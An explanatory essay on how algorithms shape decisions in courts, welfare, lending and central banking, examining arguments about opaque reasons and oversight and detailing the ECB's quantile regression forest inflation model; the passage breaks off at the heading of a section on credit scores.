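# Algorithms in interest rates, court rulings and the political agenda, and how to oversee decisions whose reasons are opaque

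## How algorithms enter decisions, and why their reasons can be hidden

Algorithmic decision-making is the use of computer programs to make, or help make, decisions about people and public policy. An algorithm is a series of fixed steps that turns inputs into an output, though the word now usually means software. Lenders use algorithms to estimate how likely an applicant is to repay a loan. Some courts use them to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, central banks use them to forecast inflation, and social platforms use them to choose which posts each user sees. Some of these programs are short formulas that a clerk could work out by hand. Others come from machine learning, in which programmers supply past examples and a fitting procedure that produces the rules. The newest are language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which are trained on text and produce text.

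When an official turns down an applicant, the applicant can often ask why and appeal if the answer is a bad one. When software has shaped the decision, there may be nobody who can answer. A decision is opaque when the people affected by it, or responsible for it, cannot learn why it came out as it did. Its reasons are the considerations that actually produced it, which may differ from a justification written afterwards. People worry about opacity largely because it can weaken oversight, the power of a person or institution to detect, contest and correct errors. The main dispute is over how much of that power remains when the reasons are unavailable.

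### How deep the algorithm goes

An algorithm's most limited role is to inform a decision, for example with a forecast that an official considers alongside other evidence and may disregard. A program has a larger role when it recommends an outcome, such as which taxpayers to audit, and a larger one still when it drafts the text of a decision, including the reasoning, for a person to correct and sign. A program makes the decision itself when its output takes effect without anyone reviewing the individual case, as when a lender's software rejects an application overnight.

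In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the philosopher John Danaher borrows a coarser scale from the debate about military drones. A system with a human *in* the loop acts only on a human command. With a human *on* the loop, it acts by itself but a person can override it. With the human *out* of the loop, it acts by itself and nobody can override it. In Danaher's example of tax enforcement, an in-the-loop program looks for suspicious returns when an official asks it to. An on-the-loop program sorts records continuously and issues audit recommendations or even court summonses, and officials then choose whether to carry them out.

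A person's formal role in a decision is a poor guide to how much that person decides. Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, an article on automation in American government agencies, observes that officials who hear appeals tend to assume the computer is infallible. If nobody ever rejects a computer's recommendation, the computer is in effect making the decision. Computers also increasingly make decisions outright. Citron and Calo (2019), in *The Automated Administrative State*, write that American agencies in the twentieth century generally used computers to assist officials, whereas computers now end people's Medicaid coverage (public health insurance for people on low incomes), refuse food stamps and remove voters from the rolls.

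### Where opacity comes from

The sociologist Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) classifies opacity by its source, which is useful because a remedy for one source does nothing for another.

Secrecy is the simplest way an algorithm's reasons can be hidden. A firm or agency knows how its program works but keeps this secret to protect a product or to stop people from gaming the system. During the California wildfires of 2018, Google displayed air-quality ratings from a private company, BreezoMeter, whose model rated the air as good while other models rated it as dangerous and people reported ash on their cars. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, expects that outsiders will never find out what went wrong. A statute or court order could quickly end this kind of secrecy by requiring the firm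 or agency to disclose how its program works.

The court order would not solve the lack of expertise, because few people have learnt to read code or statistical models. Colorado's computerised benefits system, one of Citron's examples, produced hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions on medical aid, food stamps and welfare after its launch in 2004. Calo and Citron (2020) trace errors in public-benefits systems to programmers who put wrong rules into the software, more often by mistake or inattention than on purpose. Someone who can read both the regulation and the code can see where they differ, but hardly any applicants for food stamps can do that.

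A model can also be too complex for its own makers to understand. Rudin cites researchers who trained a neural network (a model made of very many adjustable numbers in layers) to read X-rays. They noticed that it was picking up on the word "portable" in the images, although nobody had programmed it to. The word identifies the type of X-ray machine and is not direct evidence about the patient's lungs or bones. Danaher adds that programs seldom work alone. Teams add new code to old, and an output may depend on interactions among many components, so fully understanding one component explains little.

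Burrell's scheme leaves room for another source of opacity, a plausible stated reason that played no part in the decision. Language models can give such reasons for their own answers, and people do too. In machine learning, the usual case is the post-hoc explanation, an account of a model's output that someone computes or writes afterward. Typically, a technician builds a second, simpler model that imitates the original and uses it to explain the original's output.

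Rudin objects to this practice partly on logical grounds. If the imitation always matched the original, it could replace the original, so the two must differ in some cases. An imitation that agrees with the original in 90 per cent of cases gives a false account in the other 10 per cent, and the person who receives an explanation cannot tell which group she is in. Even an imitation that matched every output could give different reasons from the original's. For example, a model might predict arrest from age and criminal record, both of which correlate with race in the American data Rudin has worked with. An imitation might reproduce its predictions fairly well with the rule "predict arrest because this person is black", although the original never used race. Rudin would prefer to call such imitations "summaries of predictions".

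Her claim that explanations "must be wrong" seems too strong. An explanation can be incomplete without being false, and "your income counted against you" may be true and useful even though it omits forty other factors. But explanations can still mislead, and in one respect this is worse than secrecy, because a misled person may not realize that she lacks the real reason, as she would if she had been given none.

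### What an overseer has to know

Three groups oversee these decisions, and they look for different errors. The person affected can challenge a decision, a court or regulator can review it, and the public can hold whoever adopted the system to account through elections and the press.

Wrong inputs are the easiest errors for the affected person to find. Rudin points out that such errors must be common when a score needs many inputs: if clerks mistype 1 per cent of the entries on a form with 130, roughly 73 forms in 100 contain at least one mistake. A defendant or borrower can catch the mistake by seeing the completed form, without understanding the model.

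A wrong rule is harder to catch, but knowing the general rule may be enough to expose the error. *The Right to Explanation*, by the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, discusses an Australian program that looked for people who had been overpaid welfare. It divided a person's yearly income evenly across the fortnights of the year. Suppose a fruit picker earns $26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six. The program treats her as earning $1,000 every fortnight, even when she had no work and rightly claimed support, so she receives a debt notice. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could see what had happened to them and correct the mistake without being told how the program had handled their own file.

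The hardest error for an individual to spot alone is a decision that counts something it should not. Vredenburgh describes Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. All the applications involved a personality test, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest mark. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder. His father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the American regulator for discrimination at work. Vredenburgh asks what would have happened if his father had not been a lawyer. Most applicants would not have recognised the evidence, because they do not know what the test is supposed to measure or why an employer thinks it matters. She therefore thinks applicants need to know both the rule and the main reasons for it.

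A court or regulator can demand documents, hear experts and compare many cases, which an individual cannot, but it needs a record to work on. Calo and Citron report that automated benefit decisions were difficult to challenge partly because the systems kept no audit trail (a log from which someone could reconstruct how a result came about). In an interview with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the lawyer Richard Eppink recounts how a challenge in Idaho succeeded. His side obtained the state's Medicaid formula through discovery (the stage of a lawsuit at which each party must hand over evidence) and had experts analyse it. The judge then held that the formula violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, because it gave arbitrary results for many people. He ordered an overhaul with good data and regular testing and updates.

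Regulators can sometimes find errors without seeing how a decision was made. As a rule of thumb, the EEOC looks more closely at a hiring procedure when one group's success rate falls below four fifths of the most successful group's. If an employer hires 50 of every 100 men who apply and 35 of every 100 women, the ratio is 70 per cent, and the employer has to justify the procedure. Checking results over many cases in this way is called an outcome audit. Courts are badly placed to run one. A contributor to the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) notes that judges mostly handle cases one at a time, and that even large, well-resourced agencies have no incentive to audit themselves.

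Voters and journalists need to know that a system exists, who chose it, what policy it carries out and how it performs overall, but they do not need to see anyone's file. According to MINT Lab's summary in *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation*, Seth Lazar, another philosopher, holds that the public at large must be able to know about and challenge governing power, and that opaque systems may make this impossible. American agencies must publish many proposed rules and invite comments before adopting them. But Citron finds that programmers routinely alter policy when they translate it into code, so the computers may apply a different rule from the one the public debated.

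### The argument from opacity

The claim that hidden reasons defeat oversight draws on several writers who do not agree about everything. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. An institution exercises power over people legitimately only if someone can detect, contest and correct its errors.
2. To detect and contest an error in a decision, one must know the reasons that produced the decision.
3. As institutions rely more on algorithms, those reasons become inaccessible to the people affected, to courts and regulators, and to the public.
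4. Therefore, as institutions rely more on algorithms, their errors increasingly escape detection and correction.
5. Therefore such reliance undermines the legitimacy of their decisions, even if the decisions are accurate on average.

Danaher's own version of the argument is shorter and sets a stricter standard. He starts from the premise that legitimate procedures must allow people to take part in them and comprehend them. He argues that increasing reliance on algorithms limits both and so threatens legitimacy, a threat he calls "algocracy", on the model of democracy and bureaucracy. He values comprehension for its own sake as well as for catching mistakes. To support this, he rejects the view that only good results count, because someone who held it might have to approve of cruelty to witnesses whenever cruelty made verdicts more accurate. He also denies that a rough idea of a system's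 purpose is enough. Citizens who know only that a program picks out likely tax evaders cannot scrutinise the factors it uses, even though the state coerces them on the basis of those factors.

Danaher doubts that a human reviewer could restore what is lost. If the model is too complex, the reviewer cannot follow it either. If only experts can follow it, citizens and judges must take their word, and rule by algorithm gives way to rule by an informed elite. He admits that people already defer to experts in much of public life, but he regards this as a compromise to improve on where possible. He also grants that algorithms may catch more tax cheats and might show less bias than officials do, so he thinks simply blocking them would be a mistake.

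Citron makes the legal case for needing to know the reasons behind a decision. American administrative law protects people through individual hearings and public comment on general rules. Both depend on clear statements of reasons, and automation weakens both. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a Supreme Court decision of 1976, courts decide how much procedure a person is owed by weighing the interest at stake and the risk of error against the cost of extra safeguards. Citron argues that this test is poorly suited to weighing a high fixed cost against benefits that accumulate over many cases. For example, if experts would charge $200,000 to analyze a benefits program, the expense seems unreasonable for one claimant who lost $2,000. But if the same faulty rule has affected 5,000 claimants, the total loss is $10 million, and the expense is small by comparison. Citron therefore wants the state to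 investigate more itself, through a structured, inquisitorial form of quality control, and to rely less on individuals coming forward.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari applies the argument to whole societies. His book *Nexus* follows the evolution of human communication networks up to AI (IMF, 2024). According to a review in the Deccan Herald, he holds that democracies lose transparency, accountability and a self-correcting mechanism as computers make more decisions, since voters rarely understand what is guiding their lives. The Sociable reported that he told central bankers at a Bank for International Settlements summit in May 2024 that perhaps 1 per cent of people understand the financial system, and asked what happens when AI makes finance so complicated that nobody does. In another of his examples, from archive.tw's page *Yuval Noah Harari*, an algorithm warns a prime minister of a coming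 financial crisis and prescribes the response, but cannot explain it because no human brain could analyse the data. The prime minister is still officially in charge, but the algorithm is in control. These thought experiments and the guessed percentage illustrate the conclusion, but they are not evidence that any existing system's reasons are inaccessible.

Vredenburgh wants to protect "informed self-advocacy", the ability to give input on the rules, plan one's conduct around them, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. She argues that institutions people cannot avoid are fair and legitimate only if people have this ability, and that opacity removes it.

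Vredenburgh uses three terms from the philosopher Kathleen Creel to specify which reasons people need to know. *Functional* transparency is knowledge of the high-level rules that connect inputs to outputs. *Structural* transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out those rules, and *run* transparency is knowledge of how the program produced one output on one occasion. Vredenburgh thinks functional transparency is usually enough if people also have free help from experts, as they did when a welfare caseworker could tell them which signature was missing from a form. These experts would see many cases, so they could spot patterns that no single applicant could. On this view, the premise that one must know the reasons holds only if "reasons" includes general rules, and not if it means the full causal history of a particular decision.

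The drawback of this moderate position is that the high-level rules for a very complex model would come from a simplified imitation of the sort that Rudin distrusts. Vredenburgh recognizes the problem and calls the bad cases pseudo-explanations. She responds by sorting decisions by their stakes. When a decision with serious consequences imposes harms or withholds something people are entitled to, the right to explanation rules out procedures too opaque for people to learn how to comply. Rougher explanations may be enough when it distributes benefits.

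### Human reasons are opaque too

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent humans are. They review evidence that human decisions also have serious transparency problems. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces their case to two premises to attack it: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if so, the concern that it should be more transparent is mistaken.

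Young (2022) describes psychological research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who trace unease about algorithms to people's mistaken belief that they understand how other people decide. A judge's stated grounds, for example, seem to show how the judge reached a ruling, but they may not.

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig and colleagues argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that algorithms can be easier to inspect than human decision-makers. An investigator who has the program and its training data can change one input and run it again to see whether the result changes. No one can repeat an employer's decision with only the applicant's sex changed. This advantage depends on access, so they want the law to require firms to keep the records and make them available.

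In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues against the demand for reasons. He points out that doctors long prescribed aspirin without knowing how it worked, and were right to, because experience and trials had shown that it did. Where little is known about causes, he argues, careful testing of accuracy justifies a decision better than a plausible explanation does. Taylor draws on the philosophy of explanation to reach a similar position in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation* (2023). The explanations people want may be difficult or impossible to extract from automated systems, and she recommends judging such systems by their outcomes.

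The second step of the double-standard argument is weaker than it looks. If judges and algorithms are equally opaque, perhaps both should be more transparent. A biased formula also harms more people than a biased loan officer does, because it affects everyone in the country who meets its conditions, and they cannot avoid it by going to a different branch. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a higher standard for algorithms in two kinds of situation.

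The argument that tested accuracy can stand in for known reasons is harder to dismiss. The EEOC's rule shows that an audit of outcomes can expose a suspect procedure even when nobody has seen how it works, so a regulator, at least, doesn't always need to know the reasons. This helps an individual applicant less, since a model that is right 95 times in 100 can still have her income wrong. Testing also requires someone who wants to do it and an outcome to check against. A borrower repays or defaults, but an applicant whom the bank rejected never gets the chance to prove the forecast wrong. No later event shows whether a judge interpreted a contract correctly or which political issues a newsfeed should have shown.

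### Models that people can read

Rudin accepts that reasons matter but denies that institutions have to lose them. For high-stakes decisions, she would use only interpretable models, which are simple enough for a person to follow from inputs to output, unless there were no alternative. She calls the standard objection that simple models are less accurate a myth, at least for data in tables with meaningful columns such as age, income and number of past offences. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. Because the team could read the models, it found mistakes in the data and in its own assumptions, which improved the predictions more than any choice of algorithm did.

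Her demonstration comes from criminal justice. A method called CORELS searches for the list of if-then rules that minimises

(share of cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules),

where λ is the price of complexity. With λ at 0.01, a further rule earns its place only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. On records from Broward County, Florida, the method produced three rules. Predict an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20; if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences; or if the person has more than three priors. Otherwise predict none. The list is about as accurate as COMPAS, a secret commercial risk score in wide use in American courts. A defendant can check it in her head. She can also argue with it, for instance over whether sex belongs there at all.

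Rudin argues that institutions buy opaque models when interpretable ones are available mostly because of money. Nobody can charge for each use of three public rules, and firms that sell a secret score do not suffer the consequences when it is wrong about a prisoner. Interpretable models also take more skill and computing effort to build. She suggests a mandate that would bar institutions from deploying a black box (a model that is secret or too complicated to follow) for certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs as well. A weaker version would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate the interpretable methods were. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), a tutorial she co-wrote, criticizes most people using machine learning for never attempting an interpretable model.

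Danaher foresaw a rule of this kind and expected corporate and governmental interests to resist it. Even much milder rules have met opposition. According to *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion piece in The Contrarian, Colorado cut back its law on notice, explanation and human review of automated decisions within weeks of the US Justice Department joining a lawsuit against it.

Rudin's argument is better supported for some uses of algorithms than for others. She allows that some fields may need a black box, but says she has not met such a field in her work on health, criminal justice, energy and finance. Most of her evidence concerns forecasts from tables, where it is clear what "as accurate" means and a model with three rules can sometimes compete with one that uses 130 questions. For images, she claims only that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy.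 Her evidence applies even less to a language model that drafts a court order, since nobody has a similarly simple substitute for one.

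## The European Central Bank's inflation model and the setting of policy rates

The European Central Bank (ECB) steers inflation in the euro area by setting the policy rate, an interest rate that mortgage and savings rates tend to follow. Since the end of 2022 it has also forecast inflation with a machine-learned model that consists of hundreds of decision trees, too many for anyone to follow from inputs to output. Economists forecast inflation from tables of data, and Rudin thinks readable models do as well as opaque ones at this kind of task. People still choose the policy rate, and the model gives them a second inflation forecast and a range that shows how far the official forecast might be off.

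### From the data to the vote

A change in the policy rate takes many months to affect prices, so the ECB has to act on forecasts. Economists at the ECB and the euro area's national central banks (together, the Eurosystem) use data such as wages, energy prices and employment to project inflation, and the ECB publishes these projections every March, June, September and December. The economists run several models and then adjust the results using their judgement. For example, if a government has announced a rise in value-added tax, they can allow for it even though no model includes it.

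Most of these models are linear, which means that a given rise in wages or energy prices always has the same proportional effect on inflation. This assumption worked poorly for the ECB after the pandemic. Ciccarelli and Kornprobst (2026) report in *Still fit for purpose?* that the bank's models underestimated the surge in inflation even when economists reran them with actual energy prices and interest rates. In one of their illustrations, a 10 per cent rise in energy and food prices raises other consumer prices by 0.09 per cent in a linear model, and by 0.12 to 0.22 per cent in a model whose response depends on the state of the economy.

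Besides the central projection, or baseline, the staff prepare a risk assessment. With a baseline of 2 per cent, inflation of 3 per cent may be about as likely as 1 per cent, or much more likely. To assess these risks, the staff survey their own experts, estimate the effects of a jump in the oil price, and run statistical models that produce a distribution of outcomes. *Macro-at-Risk in the euro area* (Chahad, Mogliani and colleagues) describes a set of such models that uses about 350 indicators. Users shift the distribution to centre it on the staff projection, so the models determine only the shape of the risks around a midpoint that people have chosen.

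The projections and the risk assessment then go to the Governing Council, which consists of the ECB's six-member Executive Board and the governors of the national central banks. Its members weigh both and set the policy rate, by majority vote if they disagree.

The ECB uses the new model, a quantile regression forest, before the vote on rates. *Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence* (Arce, Klieber and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model has helped produce the short-term inflation forecast and the assessment of risks around the baseline. Unlike the models that Chahad and colleagues describe, the forest produces its own range, which the staff can compare with their projection. Some of its output directly reaches the people who vote on rates. *Quantile Regression Forests in Central Banking*, a slide presentation by the model's developers, Lenza, Moutachaker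 and Paredes (2025), reproduces charts from two speeches by Philip Lane, a member of the Executive Board. In October 2024 he showed the forest's forecasts next to the staff's, and in March 2025 he used the forest to break down recent inflation in services. It is unclear how much the forest affects rate decisions. Arce and colleagues say it made a tangible difference to the interpretation of conflicting indicators, but they give no example of a rate decision that would have been different without it.

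### How the forest makes a forecast

The model's developers, Lenza, Moutachaker and Paredes, describe their method in the working paper *Density forecasts of inflation*. They start with a monthly table dating back to December 1991. Each row holds 60 indicators, including surveys of consumers' and firms' price expectations, negotiated wages, producer and commodity prices, unemployment, building permits and interest rates. They add two earlier readings of inflation and match each month with inflation over the following three, six, nine or twelve months.

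A decision tree sorts the months in this table by asking a series of yes-or-no questions. The first might be whether wages were growing by more than 3 per cent. For the months where they were, the next might be whether unemployment was below 8 per cent. A fitting program, not a person, chooses each question. It tries many possible splits and keeps the one that best separates months followed by high inflation from months followed by low inflation. It continues until further splits stop helping or would leave fewer than ten months in a group. The final groups are called the tree's leaves.

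A single tree forecasts badly because it fits chance patterns in past data too closely. The ECB team therefore grows 500 trees and makes them differ. Each tree gets its own random draw of months from the table, with some months appearing twice and others not at all. At each split, the program may choose only from a random third of the indicators. The trees make different mistakes, which partly cancel out when the team combines their forecasts.

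To make a forecast, the program runs the current figures through every tree and notes which leaf they end up in. The past months in that leaf are the ones that the tree treats as similar to the present. In the method that the statistician Nicolai Meinshausen published in 2006, which the ECB team adopted, each past month then gets a weight:

weight of a month = the average, over all 500 trees, of 1 ÷ (number of months in today's leaf) if the month is in that leaf, and 0 if it is not.

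If March 2011 shares a leaf with today in 200 of the 500 trees, and each of those leaves contains 20 months, its weight is (200 ÷ 500) × (1 ÷ 20), or 0.02. The weights of all the months add up to 1, so the weights and the inflation that followed each month together form a probability distribution.

An invented example with five past outcomes shows how economists read off the range. A real forecast would spread the weights over many more months.

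| Inflation that followed (%) | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2.0 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 2.3 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 2.6 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| 3.1 | 0.15 | 1.00 |

The ECB charts run from the 16th to the 84th percentile, roughly the middle two thirds of the distribution. The running total first reaches 0.16 at 2.0 per cent and 0.84 at 2.6 per cent, so the range is 2.0 to 2.6 per cent. If the staff projection is 1.9 per cent, it lies below the range, and 90 per cent of the weight is on outcomes above it. Economists at the ECB would call this an upside risk, meaning a considerable chance that inflation will exceed the projection. A staff projection of 2.3 per cent would fall in the middle of the range and would not indicate an upside risk.

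The method is also limited because the forest only reweights past observations, so it can never forecast inflation higher than the highest in its data. Lenza and colleagues found that it had some difficulty with the inflation of 2021 and 2022, which was higher than any in the earlier euro area data. The linear model they used for comparison also had difficulty.

### The forest's record

Lenza and colleagues tested the forest on the two decades to December 2022. For each quarter, they fitted it only to earlier data and then compared its forecast with what happened. The table gives the typical size of the errors for headline inflation in percentage points, measured by the root mean squared error, which counts large misses more heavily. The last column shows the errors from assuming that inflation will stay at its rate of the past twelve months.

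| Months ahead | Forest | Staff projections | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 1.11 |
| 9 | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.51 |
| 12 | 1.97 | 1.65 | 1.87 |

The forest is about as accurate as the staff at six months. At twelve months it does worse than assuming no change, and the same is true for core inflation, which leaves out energy and food. Interest rates affect inflation slowly, so the forest is most accurate over the months that a rate decision can influence least. The comparison with the staff isn't perfectly fair to either side, because the forest used revised data that the staff didn't have at the time, while the staff knew about coming tax changes and the invasion of Ukraine.

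More recent evidence concerns core inflation in 2025. Arce and colleagues report that in the second and fourth quarters the forest's range lay mostly or entirely above the Eurosystem's projections, indicating upside risk, and that inflation then came out 0.2 percentage points higher than projected. The projections were more accurate when they were near the middle of the range.

This evidence is encouraging but thin. Someone guessing the direction of two misses by coin toss would get both right one time in four. The forest also had an advantage in timing. For the first quarter of 2025, for example, the economists ran it on 17 October, 29 November and 28 January, whereas the staff projection on the chart used information only up to about the middle of that period, so the last of the three ranges drew on news that the projection could not have included. The evaluation also comes from the model's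 own users. All four authors work at the ECB, and two of them, Michele Lenza and Joan Paredes, helped develop the forest.

The nearest thing to an independent test is by Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), three statisticians and economists at Swiss universities. In *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, they built their own forest of a closely related type, using about 20 data series. They tested whether its monthly forecasts for the euro area from late 2010 to April 2025 were calibrated, meaning that events given a 70 per cent probability happen about 70 per cent of the time. Their main test works like a series of bets against the forecasts, starting with a stake of 1. The bettor cannot expect to make money if the forecasts are calibrated, so large winnings are evidence that they are not. An overseer can repeat this test after every new figure without raising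 the risk of a false alarm. An ordinary test covers the whole period at once, and can miss a bad spell or let two opposite errors cancel out.

For forecasts one month ahead, the winnings rose to 100, which Grob and colleagues regard as enough for a clear rejection, but then fell below 1 and stayed there for most of the period. The forest's ranges had been too wide, so it overstated the uncertainty. At three months and beyond, the bets gave no evidence against the forest, although Grob and colleagues warn that the sample is too small for firm conclusions. Some of the linear models did worse when inflation surged in 2021 and 2022, because their ranges were much too narrow. In American data, the Swiss forest was also clearly better than a no-change forecast at twelve months, with a typical error of 1.34 points against 1.86. Grob and colleagues think this is probably because they gave it a longer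 history of past inflation. If so, the ECB forest's weakness at long horizons may come from its design and not from forests in general. However, all this is evidence about the type of model, and nobody outside the ECB appears to have published a test of the one it uses.

### What the forest can and cannot explain

The main objection to using such models in monetary policy concerns explanation rather than accuracy. Edward Robinson, chief economist of Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, told a workshop that AI models lack the "clarity of structure" that makes structural models useful to policymakers. A structural model contains explicit claims about how the economy works, such as that firms raise prices when wages rise. Finextra, which reported the speech, also quotes him as saying that language models cannot yet credibly explain their own predictions. He thinks forecasting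 should begin with a theory and end with a story, and that a model that cannot distinguish between competing stories cannot replace a structural model.

A rule proposed by the American economist John Taylor in 1993 shows how much clarity is possible. In its original form it reads

policy rate = 2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap,

where the output gap is the percentage by which the economy is producing more than it can sustain. If inflation is 3 per cent and the gap is 1 per cent, the rule gives 2 + 3 + 0.5 + 0.5, or 6 per cent. Anyone can recompute this. A critic who believes that the gap is really minus 1 per cent can work out that the rate should be 5 per cent, and the two sides then know exactly what they disagree about.

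The Taylor rule has a weakness too, because nobody can observe the output gap directly and estimates of it vary. Central bankers also treat such rules as a benchmark and depart from them when they see reason to. *How AI is forcing central banks to rethink inflation and rates* (Cingari, 2026) reports that Kevin Warsh, then the nominee to chair the US Federal Reserve, recalled that Alan Greenspan kept policy looser in the late 1990s than mechanical rules suggested and that prices stayed stable. The Taylor rule also converts economic figures into an interest rate, whereas the forest converts them into a forecast and leaves people to set the rate.

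Still, the forest is too complex for anyone to recompute its forecast by hand or point to the one coefficient they reject, even though the ECB has published the method and the full list of indicators. Arce and colleagues believe they can deal with this complexity. They say the forest can help identify which factors drive inflation risks, and they name wages and firms' selling-price expectations as the key forces behind revisions to the core inflation projections in 2025. The developers calculate each indicator's contribution with Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs and are also used to explain the credit scores behind loan prices.

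The word "drive" is ambiguous here because an indicator can move the forecast without affecting inflation. Lenza, Moutachaker and Paredes's *Forecasting euro area inflation with machine learning models* (2023), the developers' summary for a wider audience, says that the contributions are "not meant to capture economic causality". Two of the developers' results show why this warning is needed.

Euribor, the rate at which banks lend to each other, closely follows the ECB's policy rate. On average it contributes more than any other indicator to the forest's six-month inflation forecasts, and a high Euribor goes with a forecast of high inflation. A policymaker who took this as cause and effect would cut interest rates to bring inflation down, which is the opposite of what central banks do. According to the developers, the ECB raises rates when it expects inflation, so high rates are a sign that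 inflation is coming.

The other result is that commodity prices contributed very little to the forest's forecasts from 2019 to 2022, even though energy had set off the surge in inflation. Lenza and colleagues suggest that surveys of expected inflation already reflected the news about energy, so the forest got the same information from the surveys. Someone who read the breakdown as an explanation of the surge would conclude that people's expectations had caused it and that gas and oil had hardly mattered.

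Robinson is therefore right that the forest has no story of its own. Economists can write one around its output, but it can easily be false. A clear structure does not guarantee a true story either. The ECB's structural models underestimated the inflation surge because economists had estimated their equations mostly on years of low inflation. Robinson conceded in the same speech that central banks' failure to foresee how long inflation would last had called the usefulness of their models into question. He recommends using AI in satellite models that complement the core structural ones. The ECB team also describes the forest as a complement to existing models, so the two positions are similar in practice.

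The staff projections are also partly opaque, because they include the staff's judgement. Lenza and colleagues tried to use the forest to find out what that judgement does. They measured how far the staff projections and the forest's forecasts each differed from a linear model's forecasts, and found that the two gaps tended to move together, with a correlation of 0.3 to 0.4. They infer that expert judgement adds a mild non-linearity to projections that come from mostly linear models. The method is ingenious, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because both gaps subtract the same linear forecast. Whenever that forecast is unusually high or low, both gaps shift together, even if the staff and the forest have nothing else in common.

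### How far other central banks have gone

Surveys suggest that central banks use AI widely in research and cautiously elsewhere. Central Banking's *Central banks complement traditional models with AI* reports on a 2026 survey of 31 central banks' economics departments. Most still relied on traditional models for macroeconomic analysis, but most also supplemented them with machine learning or other AI. The departments rated AI's effect on their work at an average of three out of five, nearly 50 per cent higher than in 2023 and 2024, according to Central Banking's *Economics Benchmarks 2026 report*.

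A November 2025 survey by the Official Monetary and Financial Institutions Forum, a think tank, had quite different results. finews.asia's *Limited AI Use at Major Central Banks* reports that more than 60 per cent of respondents said AI tools did not yet support their core operations, and those who used them did so mainly for basic work such as summarising data. The two surveys asked about different things, and the second covered central banks' investments as well as AI. An economics department can also experiment with a forecasting model long before the rest of the bank changes how it works. Germany's Bundesbank, for example, has a model called MILA that evaluates the public communications of euro area central banks, Cingari reports.

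Researchers have also used language models to simulate the whole Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates in the United States. In *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025), the simulated members study economic indicators and the Federal Reserve's reports on regional business conditions, debate the options and vote. The best version predicted the committee's decisions in 2023 and 2024 with 93.75 per cent accuracy, which corresponds to 15 of the 16 meetings. *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs* (2025) takes a similar approach but puts more weight on differences between members, some of whom lean towards higher rates ("hawks") and others towards lower ones ("doves").

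The score of 15 out of 16 is less impressive than it sounds. The Federal Reserve left its rate unchanged at nine of those meetings, so a forecaster who always said "no change" would have scored 56 per cent. The decisions may also have been in the language models' training data, in which case the models would be partly reproducing them rather than predicting them. More importantly, the score measures agreement with the committee, so a simulation that copied the committee's mistakes would get full marks. Hou and colleagues also say their system offers transparent reasoning that fits the Federal Reserve's communications, but a text can closely resemble an official statement without showing what produced the simulated vote.

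In all of these surveys, studies and central-bank documents, people set the major policy rates, and algorithms at most forecast inflation or predict what those people will decide.

### Who answers for the rate

The law in many countries protects central bankers from being sued personally over decisions they made in good faith. Central Banking's *AI accountability in central banks* reports the view of Marianne Bechara, Alessandro Gullo and Federica Giordano, lawyers at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), that these protections may come under strain if officials rely on AI without meaningful oversight. An official who passed on a figure she had no means of questioning may find it harder to say that she exercised judgement than one who weighed the evidence and got it wrong.

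In a post on an Oxford University law blog, Liu, Gullo and Bechara (2024) list questions that a central bank should be able to answer, including whether it has enough expertise, discloses its decisions about AI and remains accountable for its actions. The ECB does fairly well on disclosure. The working paper on the forest had been public since 2023, and Lane had discussed the model's results in a speech in February 2024, although Cingari presents the blog post of April 2026 as the moment when the bank's economists revealed the model. Expertise is also less of a problem for the ECB than for a benefits office, because the people who built the forest work at the bank and can rerun it, change its inputs or drop it.

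Personal liability is probably a minor safeguard here. A family whose mortgage payments go up has no individual claim that the ECB miscalculated, because the policy rate is the same for everyone. The family depends on journalists, economists and members of the European Parliament to question the bank on its behalf. If the ECB publishes the inflation model's forecasts, these critics can check them against actual inflation, which is known within months.

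The rate decision is much harder to check because, as Ciccarelli and Kornprobst point out, nobody can run a recession twice with different interest rates. This also complicates the audit of the forecasts. Suppose the forest gives a range well above the staff projection, the Governing Council raises rates in response, and a year later inflation exactly matches the staff projection. The warning would look like a false alarm in the records, although it may have been correct and the rate rise may have worked. To tell whether the warning was correct, an auditor would need to know what the Council members thought of it at the time, and the ECB does not publish how each of them voted.

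## Loan interest set by machine-learned credit scores

The policy rate is the same for everyone, but two people who borrow the same sum on the same day may pay very different interest. Much of the difference comes from a credit score, a number that estimates how likely a person is to repay. Some lenders now calculate it with machine-learned models. A borrower usually sees only the rate the lender offers her and can't rerun the model with different inputs, as the ECB's economists can with theirs.

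### From an application to an interest rate

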